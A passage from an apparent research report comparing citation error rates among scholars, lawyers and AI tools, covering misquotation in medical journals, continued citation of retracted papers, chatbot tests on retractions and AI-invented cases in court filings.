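Strictness cannot explain all the variation between studies. Mogull compares two studies of orthopaedic journals, one with an error rate of 34.2% and the other with 17.9%. Two journals appeared in both studies, and their rates were similar in each (22.8% and 20.0% for the first journal, 15.8% and 16.2% for the second). The gap between the studies seems to come from the other journals in each sample, so some journals probably print many more errors than others.

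### How firm the figure is

| Source | Field | Who judged | Any error | Serious error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baethge and Jergas | Medicine, 46 studies | Researchers, mostly in pairs | 16.9% | 8.0% |
| Mogull | Medicine, 15 of the same studies | Specialists in each field | 14.5% | 9.4% |
| Wakeling and colleagues | All fields, mostly health and life sciences | Authors of the cited work | 16.6% | 8.1% |
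| Smith and Cumberledge | General science | The two researchers | 25% | 8.5% |
| Sarol and colleagues | Highly cited biomedical papers | Students | 39.2% | 18.0% |

(Serious errors are major errors in the medical studies, "contradicts" or "unrelated" in the survey, and "unsubstantiated" in general science. Mogull's 9.4% is his 521 major errors divided by his 5,535 quotations.)

One in six is a sound rough average for the share of citations in medical journals that misreport their source. It draws on studies by dozens of teams, and more than three quarters of those studies found error rates above 10%. There is no sign that researchers left low results unpublished. When Baethge and Jergas used a standard method to fill in studies that might be missing, the estimate rose to 18.7%. They still advise against relying on the exact figure.

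The evidence is weaker for scholarship as a whole than for medicine. The samples from other fields are small, and their overall error rates depend heavily on how the researchers counted ambiguous or partly supported claims. The same 250 citations can have an error rate of 12% or 25%, depending on how those claims are counted.

The rate of serious errors varies less. It is between 8% and 10% in four of the five rows and 7.2% in the fifth, ecology. Some of this similarity is coincidence, since the definitions differ, and the students' 18% is an exception. But judges seem to agree more on serious errors than on minor ones, so about 8% is a safer human baseline than 17%.

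### Errors in the reference list

Wrong names, dates and page numbers are probably more common than quotation errors. Wager and Middleton's 2008 review for Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, found a median bibliographic error rate of 38%, according to scriptorium's *Citation accuracy*, part of a writing tool's documentation. Rates in individual studies ranged from 4% to 67%.

Reference-management software may not have eliminated bibliographic errors, which the same page calls "a long-solved problem" for people who use it. Scheinfeld and Chung (2024), in *MEDLINE citation tool accuracy*, checked 60 references generated by the citation buttons in PubMed and Ovid, two services for searching the medical database MEDLINE, and found that none was completely correct. The test was harsh, since one small slip was enough to fail a reference. Most such slips do no harm if the reader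 can still find the article, and they are more useful as clues to how authors work.

### Why scholars misreport their sources

A misprint in a reference can show that one author copied it from another. Suppose 100 papers misprint their reference to the same article, with only 20 different misprints among them. Probably 20 authors made a fresh mistake and the other 80 copied somebody else's. If copying is just as common among authors whose references contain no misprint, then about 80% of all references to the article are copies.

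Simkin and Roychowdhury built a fuller model on this idea for physics papers. According to Chen and colleagues, the two estimated that authors copy 70% to 90% of their references from other papers' reference lists.

As the 2015 review points out, someone can read an article and still copy the reference from another paper to save typing. So copied references don't show that most authors haven't read what they cite, though people often draw that conclusion, as Simkin and Roychowdhury did. Copying a reference doesn't usually make the claim wrong either. If medical authors copied four fifths of their references and most of the copies misreported the source, the error rate would be far above 17%.

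Still, some authors plainly had not read what they cited. Stang and colleagues studied how systematic reviews cite a commentary that criticised the Newcastle–Ottawa scale, a tool for judging the quality of observational studies. According to Wakeling and colleagues, 98% of the indirect quotations presented the commentary as *supporting* use of the scale. Another team looked at citations of an obviously absurd article from the *British Medical Journal*'s Christmas issue, which prints joke research, and found that a third presented it as serious science.

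Reading only the abstract or the title is a milder version of the same habit. One respondent to Wakeling and colleagues' survey thought the citing authors had picked the paper solely because its title contained the word "transporter". Authors may also read only the abstract when a paywall blocks the full text. Chen and colleagues found that authors reported open-access papers more faithfully than other papers, which fits this explanation, though open-access papers may differ in other ways.

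Errors can also build up as a claim passes from paper to paper. If each author relied on the previous paper rather than the original, and each retelling had an independent 8% chance of a major error, about 22% of claims would have had at least one major error by the third retelling (1 − 0.92³).

Chen and colleagues looked for this drift in about 13 million pairs of sentences, each matching a sentence that reported an earlier finding with the most similar finding in the cited paper. A model trained on human ratings scored how closely the information in each pair matched, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (identical). The researchers then compared about 50,000 pairs of papers from the same field and year that cited the same claim. One paper in each pair cited only the original, while the other also cited an intermediate paper that had cited the original.

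Authors who also cited an intermediate paper reported the original less faithfully, and their scores tended to be lower when the intermediate paper's score was low. But the average difference was only 0.06 points on the five-point scale. Citing an intermediate paper doesn't prove that an author relied on it, so the comparison may understate the effect of copying. It may also reflect other differences between the two groups, since authors who cite more related papers may be summarising several findings at once. Chen and colleagues also caution that a low score need not mean an error.

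Some citation errors can be very harmful even when the average effect is small. A short letter published in 1980 reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients treated with narcotics. By 2017 more than 600 publications had cited it, and fewer than 20% of them mentioned that the patients were in hospital. Chen and colleagues link these citations to the belief that opioids carried little risk of addiction, which contributed to the opioid epidemic.

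Other causes are more ordinary. Authors revise a sentence and forget to update its reference, or see in a paper what they hoped to find. Some add a citation to please a colleague or reviewer. Cumberledge told The College Fix that the main cause in history journals "seems to be simple negligence", such as taking the wrong number from a table, but he had no data on causes.

Researchers who study citation errors also make them. In the introduction to their 2024 paper, Sarol and colleagues write that the 2015 review found a quotation error in 25.4% of medical articles. The figure was the share of references with an error, and the share of articles with at least one would be much higher.

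Few people who notice such errors act on them. In the survey by Wakeling and colleagues, 46.4% of respondents had seen an inappropriate citation of their own work and taken no action, and only 11.3% had ever acted on one. Some who wrote to authors or editors said that nothing changed. Researchers also have little reason to complain, since a citation that misreports their paper still adds to their citation count.

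## How often retracted work is cited, by scholars and by AI systems

In biomedical papers published in 2024, about one reference in 2,000 pointed to work that a journal had already retracted. From the retracted paper's side, things look much worse. On average, more than a quarter of its citations come in the years after its retraction, and only about one in twenty of those mentions the retraction. People often confuse these figures, and depending on which one they quote, scholars look either nearly faultless or hopeless. (The nearest legal equivalent is citing a precedent that a later court has overruled.)

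### The share of all references

Cabanac and Weber-Boer, in *Postretraction References in Biomedical and Clinical Sciences*, searched the reference lists of 12.2 million articles published between 2005 and 2024. They found that 15,339 of the 33.1 million references for 2024 (0.046%) were to work that a journal had already retracted, removed or withdrawn, up from 0.008% in 2005. Scholars now have far more retracted work to cite, which probably explains some of the increase. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, counted 13,210 papers whose first retraction notice dates from 2023, more than in any earlier year.

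By Cabanac and Weber-Boer's counts, 1.4% of the 2024 papers had at least one such reference. (Their abstract prints 1.69%, which doesn't match the counts beside it. It also garbles the rule for leaving references out, so they may have included some citations from the year of the retraction itself.)

Even so, this error is rare. Major quotation errors, which occur in about 8% of quotations in medical journals, are more than a hundred times as common.

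### Citations after a retraction

*Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022) covers 7,813 retracted papers in the medical database PubMed and the 169,434 citations they had received by August 2020. The average paper had 12.9 citations before the year of its retraction, 2.7 in that year and 6.2 afterwards, so 28% of its citations came after the retraction year. Earlier studies reviewed there found shares of 23% in genetics and 50% in clinical neurosurgery.

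The share of a paper's citations that come after its retraction is a poor measure of carelessness, because it depends on how fast journals act. If a journal retracts a paper within months, nearly all of the paper's citations will come after the retraction.

Comparing retracted papers with similar unretracted ones is more useful. Mohasel Arjomandi matched each of 11,788 papers retracted between 2000 and 2021 with a paper from the same journal and year. The retracted papers drew about 1.3 times as many citations as their matches before retraction, and 0.47 times as many two years after. Relative to the matched papers, their citations fell by nearly two thirds.

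*Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted*, a systematic review, seems to contradict this. It reports that 30% of the retracted articles with any citations had more after retraction than before, and suggests that retraction did not reduce citations. But part of its evidence is that each article's running total of citations kept growing, and that total can't fall even if retraction reduces new citations.

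A few retracted papers account for many of the citations made well after retraction. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, drew 400 retracted papers at random and found 397 of them in OpenAlex, an open index of research. Other works had cited 53% of those 397 at least a year after retraction. There were 2,210 such citations in total. The median paper had one, and a single paper had 637.

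### How many citing authors mention the retraction

Hsiao and Schneider also examined passages that cited retracted work in papers with open full text. They searched 13,252 passages published after the year of retraction for words such as "retract" and "withdrawn", in the citing sentence or the five sentences on either side, and checked the matches by hand. They also counted citing the retraction notice alongside the paper as an acknowledgment. Only 722 passages, or 5.4%, acknowledged the retraction. The search would have missed authors who used other words, but earlier studies of ordinary retracted papers mostly found similar rates.

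Citations that don't mention the retraction are seldom critical. Bar-Ilan and Halevi (2017), in *Post retraction citations in context*, read 238 documents that cited articles retracted in 2014 and found that the vast majority cited them positively, even when the retraction was for fabricated data.

Works that cite a retracted paper acknowledge the retraction much more often when it is well publicized. The *Lancet* paper by Andrew Wakefield that linked the MMR vaccine to autism is probably the best-known retraction in medicine. According to *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al*, 38% of the works citing it between 2005 and 2010 documented its partial retraction. After the full retraction in 2010, the share rose to 72% for 2011 to 2018. For two retracted Covid-19 papers, the share was 47.5%, according to a study that Hsiao and Schneider review.

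Citations of obscure retracted papers are less likely to mention the retraction. Schneider, Ye and colleagues followed one fraudulent clinical trial report for 11 years after its retraction. Hsiao and Schneider report that only five of 112 later citations mentioned the retraction. Schneider, Ye and colleagues also examined 161 papers that cited the papers describing the trial's methods or results. Of these, 23 relied on information from the retracted report without citing it. A count of references to retracted work would miss those 23, as would a retraction alert that checks reference lists.

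### Authors who could not have known

Many authors cite a paper before its journal retracts it, and they have done nothing wrong. A fair baseline has to exclude these citations, but some published rates include them.

Mohasel Arjomandi found that 218,561 biomedical papers from 2015 to 2023, or 2.1%, cited work that journals had retracted by January 2024. He also found that only 103,349 papers from the longer period of 2000 to 2023, about 0.5%, cited work in a year after its retraction. Even if all of these were among the 218,561, more than half of the 218,561 would have cited retracted work only in the year of its retraction or earlier.

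Manusights' *How often do recent papers cite retracted research?* (2026) has the same limitation. The company, which runs a reference checker, found that 162 of 744,770 references in selected 2025 papers pointed to retracted work. But it used each cited paper's status in June 2026, so some may have been retracted after they were cited. In September it corrected its page, which had implied that checking references before submission could have prevented these citations.

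Hsiao and Schneider counted citations only from the calendar year after a retraction, which excludes most, but not all, citations in articles submitted before the retraction. They cite a median delay of 224 days between submission and publication in medical journals, so an article submitted in September and published in February may cite a paper retracted in December. If retractions and publications were spread evenly through the year, about a fifth of the citations published in the calendar year after a retraction would appear within 224 days of it. *Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology* used a safer rule and counted citations only from a full year after each retraction.

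### Why other authors miss the notice

Schneider wrote in *The Hill* in 2023 that when retracted work is cited, "almost always it's because nobody noticed" (quoted on her website, Schneider 2025). Some databases make retractions easy to miss. In one comparison described by Hsiao and Schneider, PubMed labelled all 150 retracted papers in a sample, while the nursing database CINAHL, as supplied by EBSCO, labelled none. On publishers' own sites, 12% of the PDFs had no label.

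The lists of retractions disagree as well. Enago's *Why Retractions Don't Reach the Papers That Cite Them* describes a combined list of 49,924 publications that at least one of four services (Crossref, Retraction Watch, Scopus and Web of Science) had flagged as retracted. All four had flagged only 3% of them, though this may be partly because some services don't index some of the papers. The usual reference is the Retraction Watch database, which Crossref now distributes. The October 2026 copy listed 62,735 retracted papers, but Mohasel Arjomandi found that it lacked 3,205 papers that PubMed flags, most of them with notices from 2024 or later.

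Better labels may not be enough to stop people citing retracted papers. The ophthalmology researchers found no significant difference in later citations between articles with and without the word "retraction" in their titles. The authors Bar-Ilan and Halevi studied cited papers that had clear retraction notices on the publisher's site. An author who works from a PDF saved years earlier, or copies a reference from another paper, doesn't return to the page with the notice.

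Alerts in reference managers should help these authors, since the alerts cover references already saved. Zotero, for example, compares a user's library with Retraction Watch's database and warns of matches. But alerts can't help authors who type or paste in their references, and they miss retractions that aren't in the database.

Citing retracted work is only weak evidence that something else is wrong with a paper. Mohasel Arjomandi followed papers for almost three years from January 2024. Among papers other than reviews, journals retracted 0.35% of those with one retracted reference and 0.036% of those with none. Part of this tenfold difference remained when he compared papers within the same journal and year. Still, more than 99% of the papers with one retracted reference were not retracted in that time.

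### Tests of chatbots and research tools

Chatbots rarely mention unprompted that a paper has been retracted. In *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, Thelwall et al. (2025) asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to rate the quality of 217 much-discussed papers that had been retracted or seriously questioned, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. The prompt asked about quality rather than retraction, but that would be a weak excuse for a human referee who rated a retracted paper highly.

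Asking a model directly whether a paper has been retracted helps a little. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without web search the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted papers and asked whether each had been retracted. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B recognised 18% of the retractions, Google's Gemma 3 16% and DeepSeek R1 12%. The detailed reasons they gave were usually wrong. False alarms were rare, with 55 in about 49,000 usable answers about the full texts of other papers.

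Other researchers have tested tools as people use them. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested the free versions of nine tools between June and September 2025. They used 15 retracted articles: the ten most cited, and five that journals had retracted shortly before 23 May 2025. For each article, they asked the tools for an overview of its topic, a list of relevant papers and a summary of the article. They then asked whether the article had been retracted and why.

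| Tool | Used the article in an overview or list without warning (of 15) | All five answers correct (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | 2 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 3 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Gemini | 3 | 6 |
| Claude | 6 | 7 |
| Perplexity | 6 | 5 |
| Consensus | 6 | 0 |
| ScienceOS | 6 | 0 |
| SciSpace | 8 | 0 |

Only the bottom three tools were built for research. With just 15 articles, small differences between tools mean little, but none of those three got every answer right for any article. The middle column also overstates how well the tools did, because it counts a tool as correct even if it failed to find the article.

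Tests on other papers gave very uneven results. Gu and colleagues asked ChatGPT (GPT-4o) questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. The answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three, according to a 2025 *MIT Technology Review* article reposted by beSpacific. Labenbacher and colleagues say the same study found unacknowledged use in more than 70% of prompts, which is hard to reconcile with five cases out of 21. The magazine also put questions based on those 21 papers to research tools. Elicit referred to five of the papers, Perplexity to 11 and Ai2 ScholarQA to 17. In a test with stem-cell research, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted articles in their answers, according to *Dead Science Walking* (2026).

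Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports on a test in which researchers gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references and asked which were retracted. The chatbots' answers were unreliable and inconsistent.

All of these tests used models that are now more than a year old, so the exact scores probably no longer hold.

### Training data, search indexes and retraction feeds

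A model without web access knows only what was in its training data, and that data often includes the paper without the notice. Gracia searched peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers used to train language models, for 38,422 papers retracted before December 2022. About 12,200 were there. For 79% of a checked sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. (An AI model did the checking, with little human review.)

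Even when a retraction notice is in the training data, a model may not connect it to the paper. The 161 retractions Thelwall studied were all issued at least nine months before the models' training data ended, and journalists and scientists had discussed many of them widely. The models had still learned something about them, since all three recognised the same 14 papers, and independent guesses would have produced an overlap of less than one.

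A tool with live search can look up a paper's current status, but only if its index stores that status and the tool passes it to the model. This information is available from OpenAlex, which flagged 392 of the 397 papers in Gracia's sample as retracted, and Crossref and PubMed publish similar information. Labenbacher and colleagues suspect that the research tools did badly because they relied on seldom-updated databases, though the cause couldn't be established from the test.

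Models seem able to use a label when given one. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected versions of passages from EU law and asked which applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected version 53% of the time, close to chance. With dates and a label marking the correction, the four larger models chose the corrected version 99% to 100% of the time. Retraction labels may not work quite as well, because marking one of two versions as the correction nearly gives the answer away. Still, the result suggests that missing information is a larger obstacle than poor reasoning.

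Uploaded files are a harder case, because a PDF saved before the retraction contains no notice. Tay calls them a blind spot in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?* Tay also found that several tools, including Ai2 ScholarQA, flagged a well-publicised retraction. But Ai2 ScholarQA had referred to 17 of the 21 retracted imaging papers, so a tool that flags a famous retraction may still miss obscure ones.

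### Whether the rates can be compared

The rates for scholars and AI systems can't yet be compared. The 0.046% for scholars is a share of everything they cite. In the AI tests, researchers start with papers they know are retracted and ask questions designed to bring them up. SciSpace's 8 out of 15 therefore doesn't show that half of its references, or even 1%, are to retracted work.

*Dead Science Walking* proposes a score for AI systems that is closer to the human measure:

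*R* = 1 − (retracted works cited as support without warning) / (all citations that support a claim).

Almost anyone would score well on this measure. The proposal puts the expected score of a system that cites broadly at about 0.998. Scholars would score about 0.9996 if all their references supported claims and about 5% of their references to retracted work came with a warning. A program that picked papers at random and never checked for retractions would also score about 0.9996 if four in every 10,000 publications were retracted, which is the rate since 2012 that Lab Manager reports from Schneider. A high score therefore shows mainly that retractions are rare. The score becomes informative on topics where retracted papers are common, but nobody has measured how often scholars cite retracted work on those topics.

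Rates of acknowledgement are hard to compare because Labenbacher and colleagues included Wakefield's paper and other famous retractions, which makes the 5.4% rate for ordinary papers too low a benchmark. For Wakefield's paper, a fairer benchmark would be the 72% of citing authors who documented its retraction. But that figure covers only authors who chose to cite the paper, whereas the tools also got credit for leaving it out.

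The allowance for timing should apply to AI systems too. A model without search can't account for a retraction issued after its training data ended, just as an author can't account for one issued after their own paper was published. The allowance should not apply to a tool that searches a live index, because it isn't limited to its training data.

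## Citation errors in legal briefs before and after AI

Medicine has dozens of studies of quotation errors, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often lawyers misreported their sources in briefs before AI. The human baseline in law comes from an incidental result of one AI experiment, anecdotes, and the impressions of people who read briefs for a living. There is much more evidence from 2023 onwards, but nearly all of it consists of cases in which somebody got caught.

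### Slips in appellate briefs from 2012 to 2021

To test citation-checking software, Liu and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from 245 briefs filed in the federal courts of appeals between 2012 and 2021, planted errors in half of the excerpts and asked AI models to find them. GPT-5 sometimes flagged passages that had not been altered. The researchers checked these apparent false alarms and found that some were real mistakes in the briefs as filed. They list 17 such mistakes, from 13 cases.

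Seven of the 17 errors are misspelled case names, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*, a well-known Supreme Court decision. Three are wrong volume numbers, including "624 F.3d" for "642 F.3d", and two are wrong page numbers. The other five are misquotations. One brief has "jurisdiction over all" where the source has "jurisdiction of all", which is harmless. Another has "avoiding an abrupt change" where the source has "an abrupt and unexpected change", and in some disputes the missing "unexpected" could matter.

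The excerpts contained about 4,200 citations, so the rate is

17 / 4,200 ≈ 0.4%.

This rate is a lower bound, and probably well below the true rate. The researchers evaluated only 30% of the dataset. If all 17 mistakes came from that part, the right denominator is about 1,260 citations and the rate is 1.3%. They also re-examined only the flags for non-existent cases, mismatched names and misquotations. They would have missed a real case cited for something it didn't decide, so the sample provides no legal equivalent of medicine's 8% rate of major quotation errors.

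Liu and colleagues also set aside 22 doubtful passages, some because the difference might be a matter of style and others because they couldn't find the case but couldn't rule out that it existed. Counting all 22 as errors would bring the total to 39, which is 0.9% of 4,200 citations or 3.1% of 1,260.

At least two of the cases they couldn't find look like typing errors. "353 S.E.2 19" lacks the "d" of "S.E.2d", the second series of a regional reporter. "715 F. Supp. 270 (D.R.I. 2010)" probably lacks a "2d", since the first series of that reporter ended in the 1990s. Anyone who looked up either citation exactly as printed might suspect the lawyer of inventing a case. (Software had converted the briefs from PDFs to text, which can drop a character, so a few of the slips may not be the lawyers' own.)

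Appellate briefs also probably contain fewer citation errors than other legal filings. Liu and colleagues chose them because they expected the citations to be good. By the time a case reaches appeal, the lawyers have usually researched the main issues once already, and they often have weeks to write. A motion that a lawyer finishes the night before a trial-court deadline probably has more mistakes, but there are no figures on how many more.

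### Invented, misquoted and outdated cases before AI

Liu and colleagues give only one example of an invented citation from before AI, the 2009 Puerto Rico case *Gonzalez-Ayala v. United States*. In a blog post about the same research, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson say such citations were "exceedingly rare" before generative AI.

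Nonexistent cases were probably rare in legal briefs before generative AI, because opposing lawyers had every reason to look up the other side's cases and would have benefited from finding that one didn't exist. But nobody kept a list, and a judge who couldn't find a case in 2009 may well have blamed a typing error and moved on. In *Strong Democracies Need Reliable Citations*, Alsbrook says in a footnote that lawyers could cite nonexistent cases before generative AI, especially since so much precedent is available only for a price. She adds that the problem has since grown significantly, but gives no rate for either period.

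Alsbrook, a law professor at Mercer University, is more concerned with real cases that lawyers misreport. Her earlier article, *Untangling Unreliable Citations*, describes how a Kansas judge used the words "painstaking specificity" about a rule for questioning a company's representative under oath. The wording in the rule is only "reasonable particularity". Other lawyers and judges repeated the judge's phrase without checking where it came from, and Kansas courts now disagree about what the rule requires. In law, this kind of secondary quotation can change the rule that courts apply if it is repeated enough.

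Alsbrook also complains about "(cleaned up)", a label that the lawyer Jack Metzler proposed in 2017. Writers use it to show that they have removed brackets, ellipses and nested quotation marks from a quotation to make it easier to read. She says that some writers now use it to hide substantive changes. The label also makes misquotations harder to count, because a text search would flag a quotation that was only cleaned up as wrong. One of the five misquotations in Liu and colleagues' list consists only of missing brackets.

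Other people who know legal writing well describe the same carelessness, also without figures. In *Bryan Garner on Words*, Garner says that authorities on legal writing told lawyers for decades to check their citations and that lawyers often ignored them. Bloomberg Law's *Paying Hidden 'AI Tax' May Help Lawyers Stop the Slop* (2025) says that misquotation and even deliberate misrepresentation are old problems for judges, and that AI has increased their volume.

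Itai Gurari, chief executive of the legal research company Judicata, ran its software on two large, prominent firms' briefs in a case before the California Supreme Court. According to Above the Law, he found many citation errors, including misquotations. One brief also cited a decision that lawyers were not allowed to cite because the court had agreed to review it. Most of the errors were in the losing side's brief. Gurari was advertising a product that finds such errors, and Above the Law gives no counts, so this anecdote shows only that lawyers at large, prominent firms can be careless with citations in an important case.

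Lawyers also leave out cases they should have cited. *In Survey, Judges Say Lawyers' Incomplete Research Impacts Case Outcomes* (Ambrogi, 2018) reports on a survey of 109 federal and state judges by the research company Casetext. Most said they see lawyers miss relevant precedent and that such omissions have affected the outcome of a motion or proceeding. Omissions aren't citation errors, and Casetext sold a way to find missing cases, but the answers suggest that judges did not find lawyers' research very thorough even before AI.

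There also doesn't seem to be a count of how often briefs cite overruled precedent. The nearest study, *How Courts Do and Don’t Respond to Statutory Overrides*, is about judges. Lower courts soon rely less on a Supreme Court decision after the Court overrules it, but citation patterns change very little when Congress passes a law to override a decision. Even a decade later, courts routinely cite many of the overridden decisions as controlling. The study attributes this mostly to a lack of information rather than defiance, and partly to how legal research services label cases.

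Those services include *citators*, which list the later decisions that cite a case and flag any that overruled or criticised it. Their results often differ. Paul Hellyer examined 357 pairs of decisions in which at least one of the three main citators, Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite, labelled the later decision's treatment of the earlier one as negative. According to LLRX's *Is it a “Good” Case?* (2019), all three labelled the treatment negative in only 53 pairs, or 15%. Shepard's and KeyCite missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative treatments in the sample, and BCite more than two thirds. The true miss rates are probably higher, because the sample could not include negative treatments that all three missed. A lawyer could therefore check every case in a citator and still cite one that is no longer good law.

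### *Mata v. Avianca* and the cases since

In 2023, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research a brief in *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. The brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist, including one called *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the cases, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. According to Charlotin's summary, Judge Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, more for failing to check the cases and then defending them than for the original mistake.

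*Mata* became famous, but Charlotin lists a few earlier decisions of the same kind. In one, from May 2023, a man without a lawyer had cited fictitious authorities to a court in Western Australia.

Damien Charlotin, a French legal scholar, started his list in April 2025. According to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), he finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. He generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party relied on AI-invented material, though he makes exceptions for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed.

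Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that the list held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, roughly 90% of them written that year. Robert reports that it held 2,334 by 23 November 2026.

Many of these cases also involve real authorities cited for things they do not support. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports this error in 933 (42%) of the 2,203 matters on the list in October 2026. Alsbrook describes an example from a 2024 appeal, in which the brief presented *Hydrick v. Hunter* as a case about officials unlawfully taking a parent's child. *Hydrick* is about the confinement of sex offenders, and the words "parent" and "child" appear nowhere in it.

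Errors like this may be a growing share of the total. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, as saying in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. The 42% is probably too low, because misused real cases are harder to detect than invented ones.

The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin had logged 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third, and 117 for the fourth by late November. He mainly credits better AI models and tools, and he told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

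Some of this decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from before 2026. But the list had only about 712 in the last days of 2025, so he must have added about 230 older decisions after the year ended, raising the pre-2026 total by a third. The third-quarter count would have to rise by only 23% to match the first quarter's current figure. The first quarter will presumably gain fewer late additions, since he has had longer to find those cases. It will take until some time in 2027 to tell whether the decline is real.

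If it is real, better models are a plausible cause, but the evidence is mixed. Liu and colleagues found no steady improvement in the free versions of ChatGPT up to late 2025, though newer models may have done better. Lawyers may also have become more careful, or judges may have stopped writing about every fake citation they see.

It is also hard to know how many of the errors came from AI. On 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court decided *State v. Smith*, in which a lawyer's brief had cited two fictitious cases. She admitted that she hadn't checked the citations properly and couldn't explain how they got there, but said she had not used generative AI to write that part of the brief. Her denial doesn't prove that AI played no part, and the court did not determine where the citations came from. A different tracker, run by Axis Intelligence, listed the case as an AI incident anyway, according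 to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026).

In 2009, hardly anyone outside the courtroom would have heard about those two citations. Since *Mata*, judges have been looking for fake cases, and people assume that AI invented any that turn up. Some of the increase since 2023 must come from this extra attention. But the attention can't explain most of the increase, because courts would hardly have overlooked hundreds of invented cases every year before ChatGPT, and in many of the recent cases lawyers have admitted using AI.

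### One case in 41,000

Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* reports that these cases are a very small share of all US court cases. In spring 2026, Charlotin's list had more than 955 US cases, while the legal database Docket Alarm had about 40 million US cases filed since the start of 2023. That is about one documented case in 41,000, or 0.002%. The 40 million cases included about 200 million filings, so the rate per filing is about one in 209,000.

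Clio sells AI tools to lawyers, but it acknowledges two weaknesses in this estimate. The count includes only errors that somebody caught, and the denominator includes all cases, even those in which nobody used AI.

Another problem is that the estimate spreads the documented cases over more than three years, although most of them are recent. By October 2026, 1,492 of the 2,184 cases then on Charlotin's list, or 68%, were from the United States, according to the legal AI company Vaquill AI. If the same share applies to the 1,273 decisions he logged for the first three quarters of 2026, about 870 of those were American. Docket Alarm's figures work out to roughly a million new US cases a month, or about nine million in nine months. That is one documented case for every 10,000 or so new cases, four times Clio's rate.

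Most court cases also give nobody an occasion to invent a precedent. Clio's own figures imply an average of five filings per case, and many cases are debt claims or evictions that end without anyone writing a legal argument. The rate that matters to a judge reading an AI-assisted brief is

*d* / (*b* × *a* × *c*),

where *d* is the documented rate, *b* is the share of cases in which somebody files a brief that cites precedent, *a* is the share of those in which somebody used AI for it, and *c* is the share of AI-invented or misreported citations that a judge catches, writes about and Charlotin then finds. (More exactly, *c* is a share of affected cases, not of citations.)

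Nobody knows *b* or *c*. Bloomberg Law's reporting from November 2025 bears on *a*: nearly 70% of the lawyers it surveyed said they used AI in legal research, but that is a share of lawyers, not of briefs. If *a* is 25%, *b* is 10% and *c* is 20%, one documented case in 41,000 would mean that about one AI-assisted case in 205 has a bad citation from AI. If *c* is 2% instead, it would be about one in 20. The published estimate is compatible with both rates, so it gives almost no information about how risky it is to rely on AI for a brief.

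The rate of one in 41,000 also can't be compared with error rates from before AI. Liu and colleagues looked at only a few excerpts from each brief in a sample of 245 and found slips in the briefs of 13 cases, or about one in 19. Charlotin would not have listed any of those slips, since no court wrote about them and AI was not involved. Comparing the two rates would therefore wrongly suggest that lawyers had become two thousand times more careful since ChatGPT came out.

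### Lawyers and people representing themselves

Most of the people on Charlotin's list are not lawyers. *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (Pfefferkorn) analysed the US cases Charlotin had found by October 2025. People representing themselves were responsible in 160 of them, and lawyers or paralegals in 114. By spring 2026, people without lawyers accounted for more than 60% of the US cases, according to the copy of Clio's article on LexBlog. Liu and colleagues say that this share has risen every year. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that people without lawyers are also the majority worldwide.

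Lawyers were responsible for fewer than 400 of the 955 cases in Clio's estimate, which is less than one in 100,000 of all US cases filed. This doesn't mean that lawyers make these errors at a lower rate than non-lawyers, because there are no figures for how many AI-assisted briefs each group filed.

Pfefferkorn found that, of the 129 firms and public offices involved, half were lawyers practising alone and another 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. Most American law firms are small, so small firms would make up most of the list even if every firm made these errors equally often. The list also includes big firms, two of them with more than 1,000 lawyers. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, and one of them was responsible for four cases within 30 days.

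Only 34 of the 114 decisions named the AI tool. Of those, 18 involved ChatGPT and six involved Westlaw's AI tools, so paying for a specialist legal service did not always prevent citation errors. These numbers don't show which tool is safer, because far more people may have used ChatGPT.

Differences in who wrote the briefs also distort any comparison of citation errors before and after AI. The evidence from before 2023 comes mainly from lawyers' work in appeals courts, whereas most of the recent cases involve people with no legal training. Many of them would once have cited few precedents or none. Liu and colleagues quote a federal court in Virginia as saying that AI tools make it easier for people without lawyers to write "voluminous pleadings".

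A tenant who would have sent the judge a two-page letter in 2015 can now file a brief with twenty citations with the help of AI. If two of them are fake, the court has more bad citations to deal with than before, but the tenant hasn't become a worse researcher than the lawyers in Liu and colleagues' sample. Without AI, the tenant would often have to argue without case law, while a lawyer would do the research by hand. Comparing AI with research by hand would require counting errors in similar briefs that lawyers wrote with and without AI.

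## References to papers that do not exist

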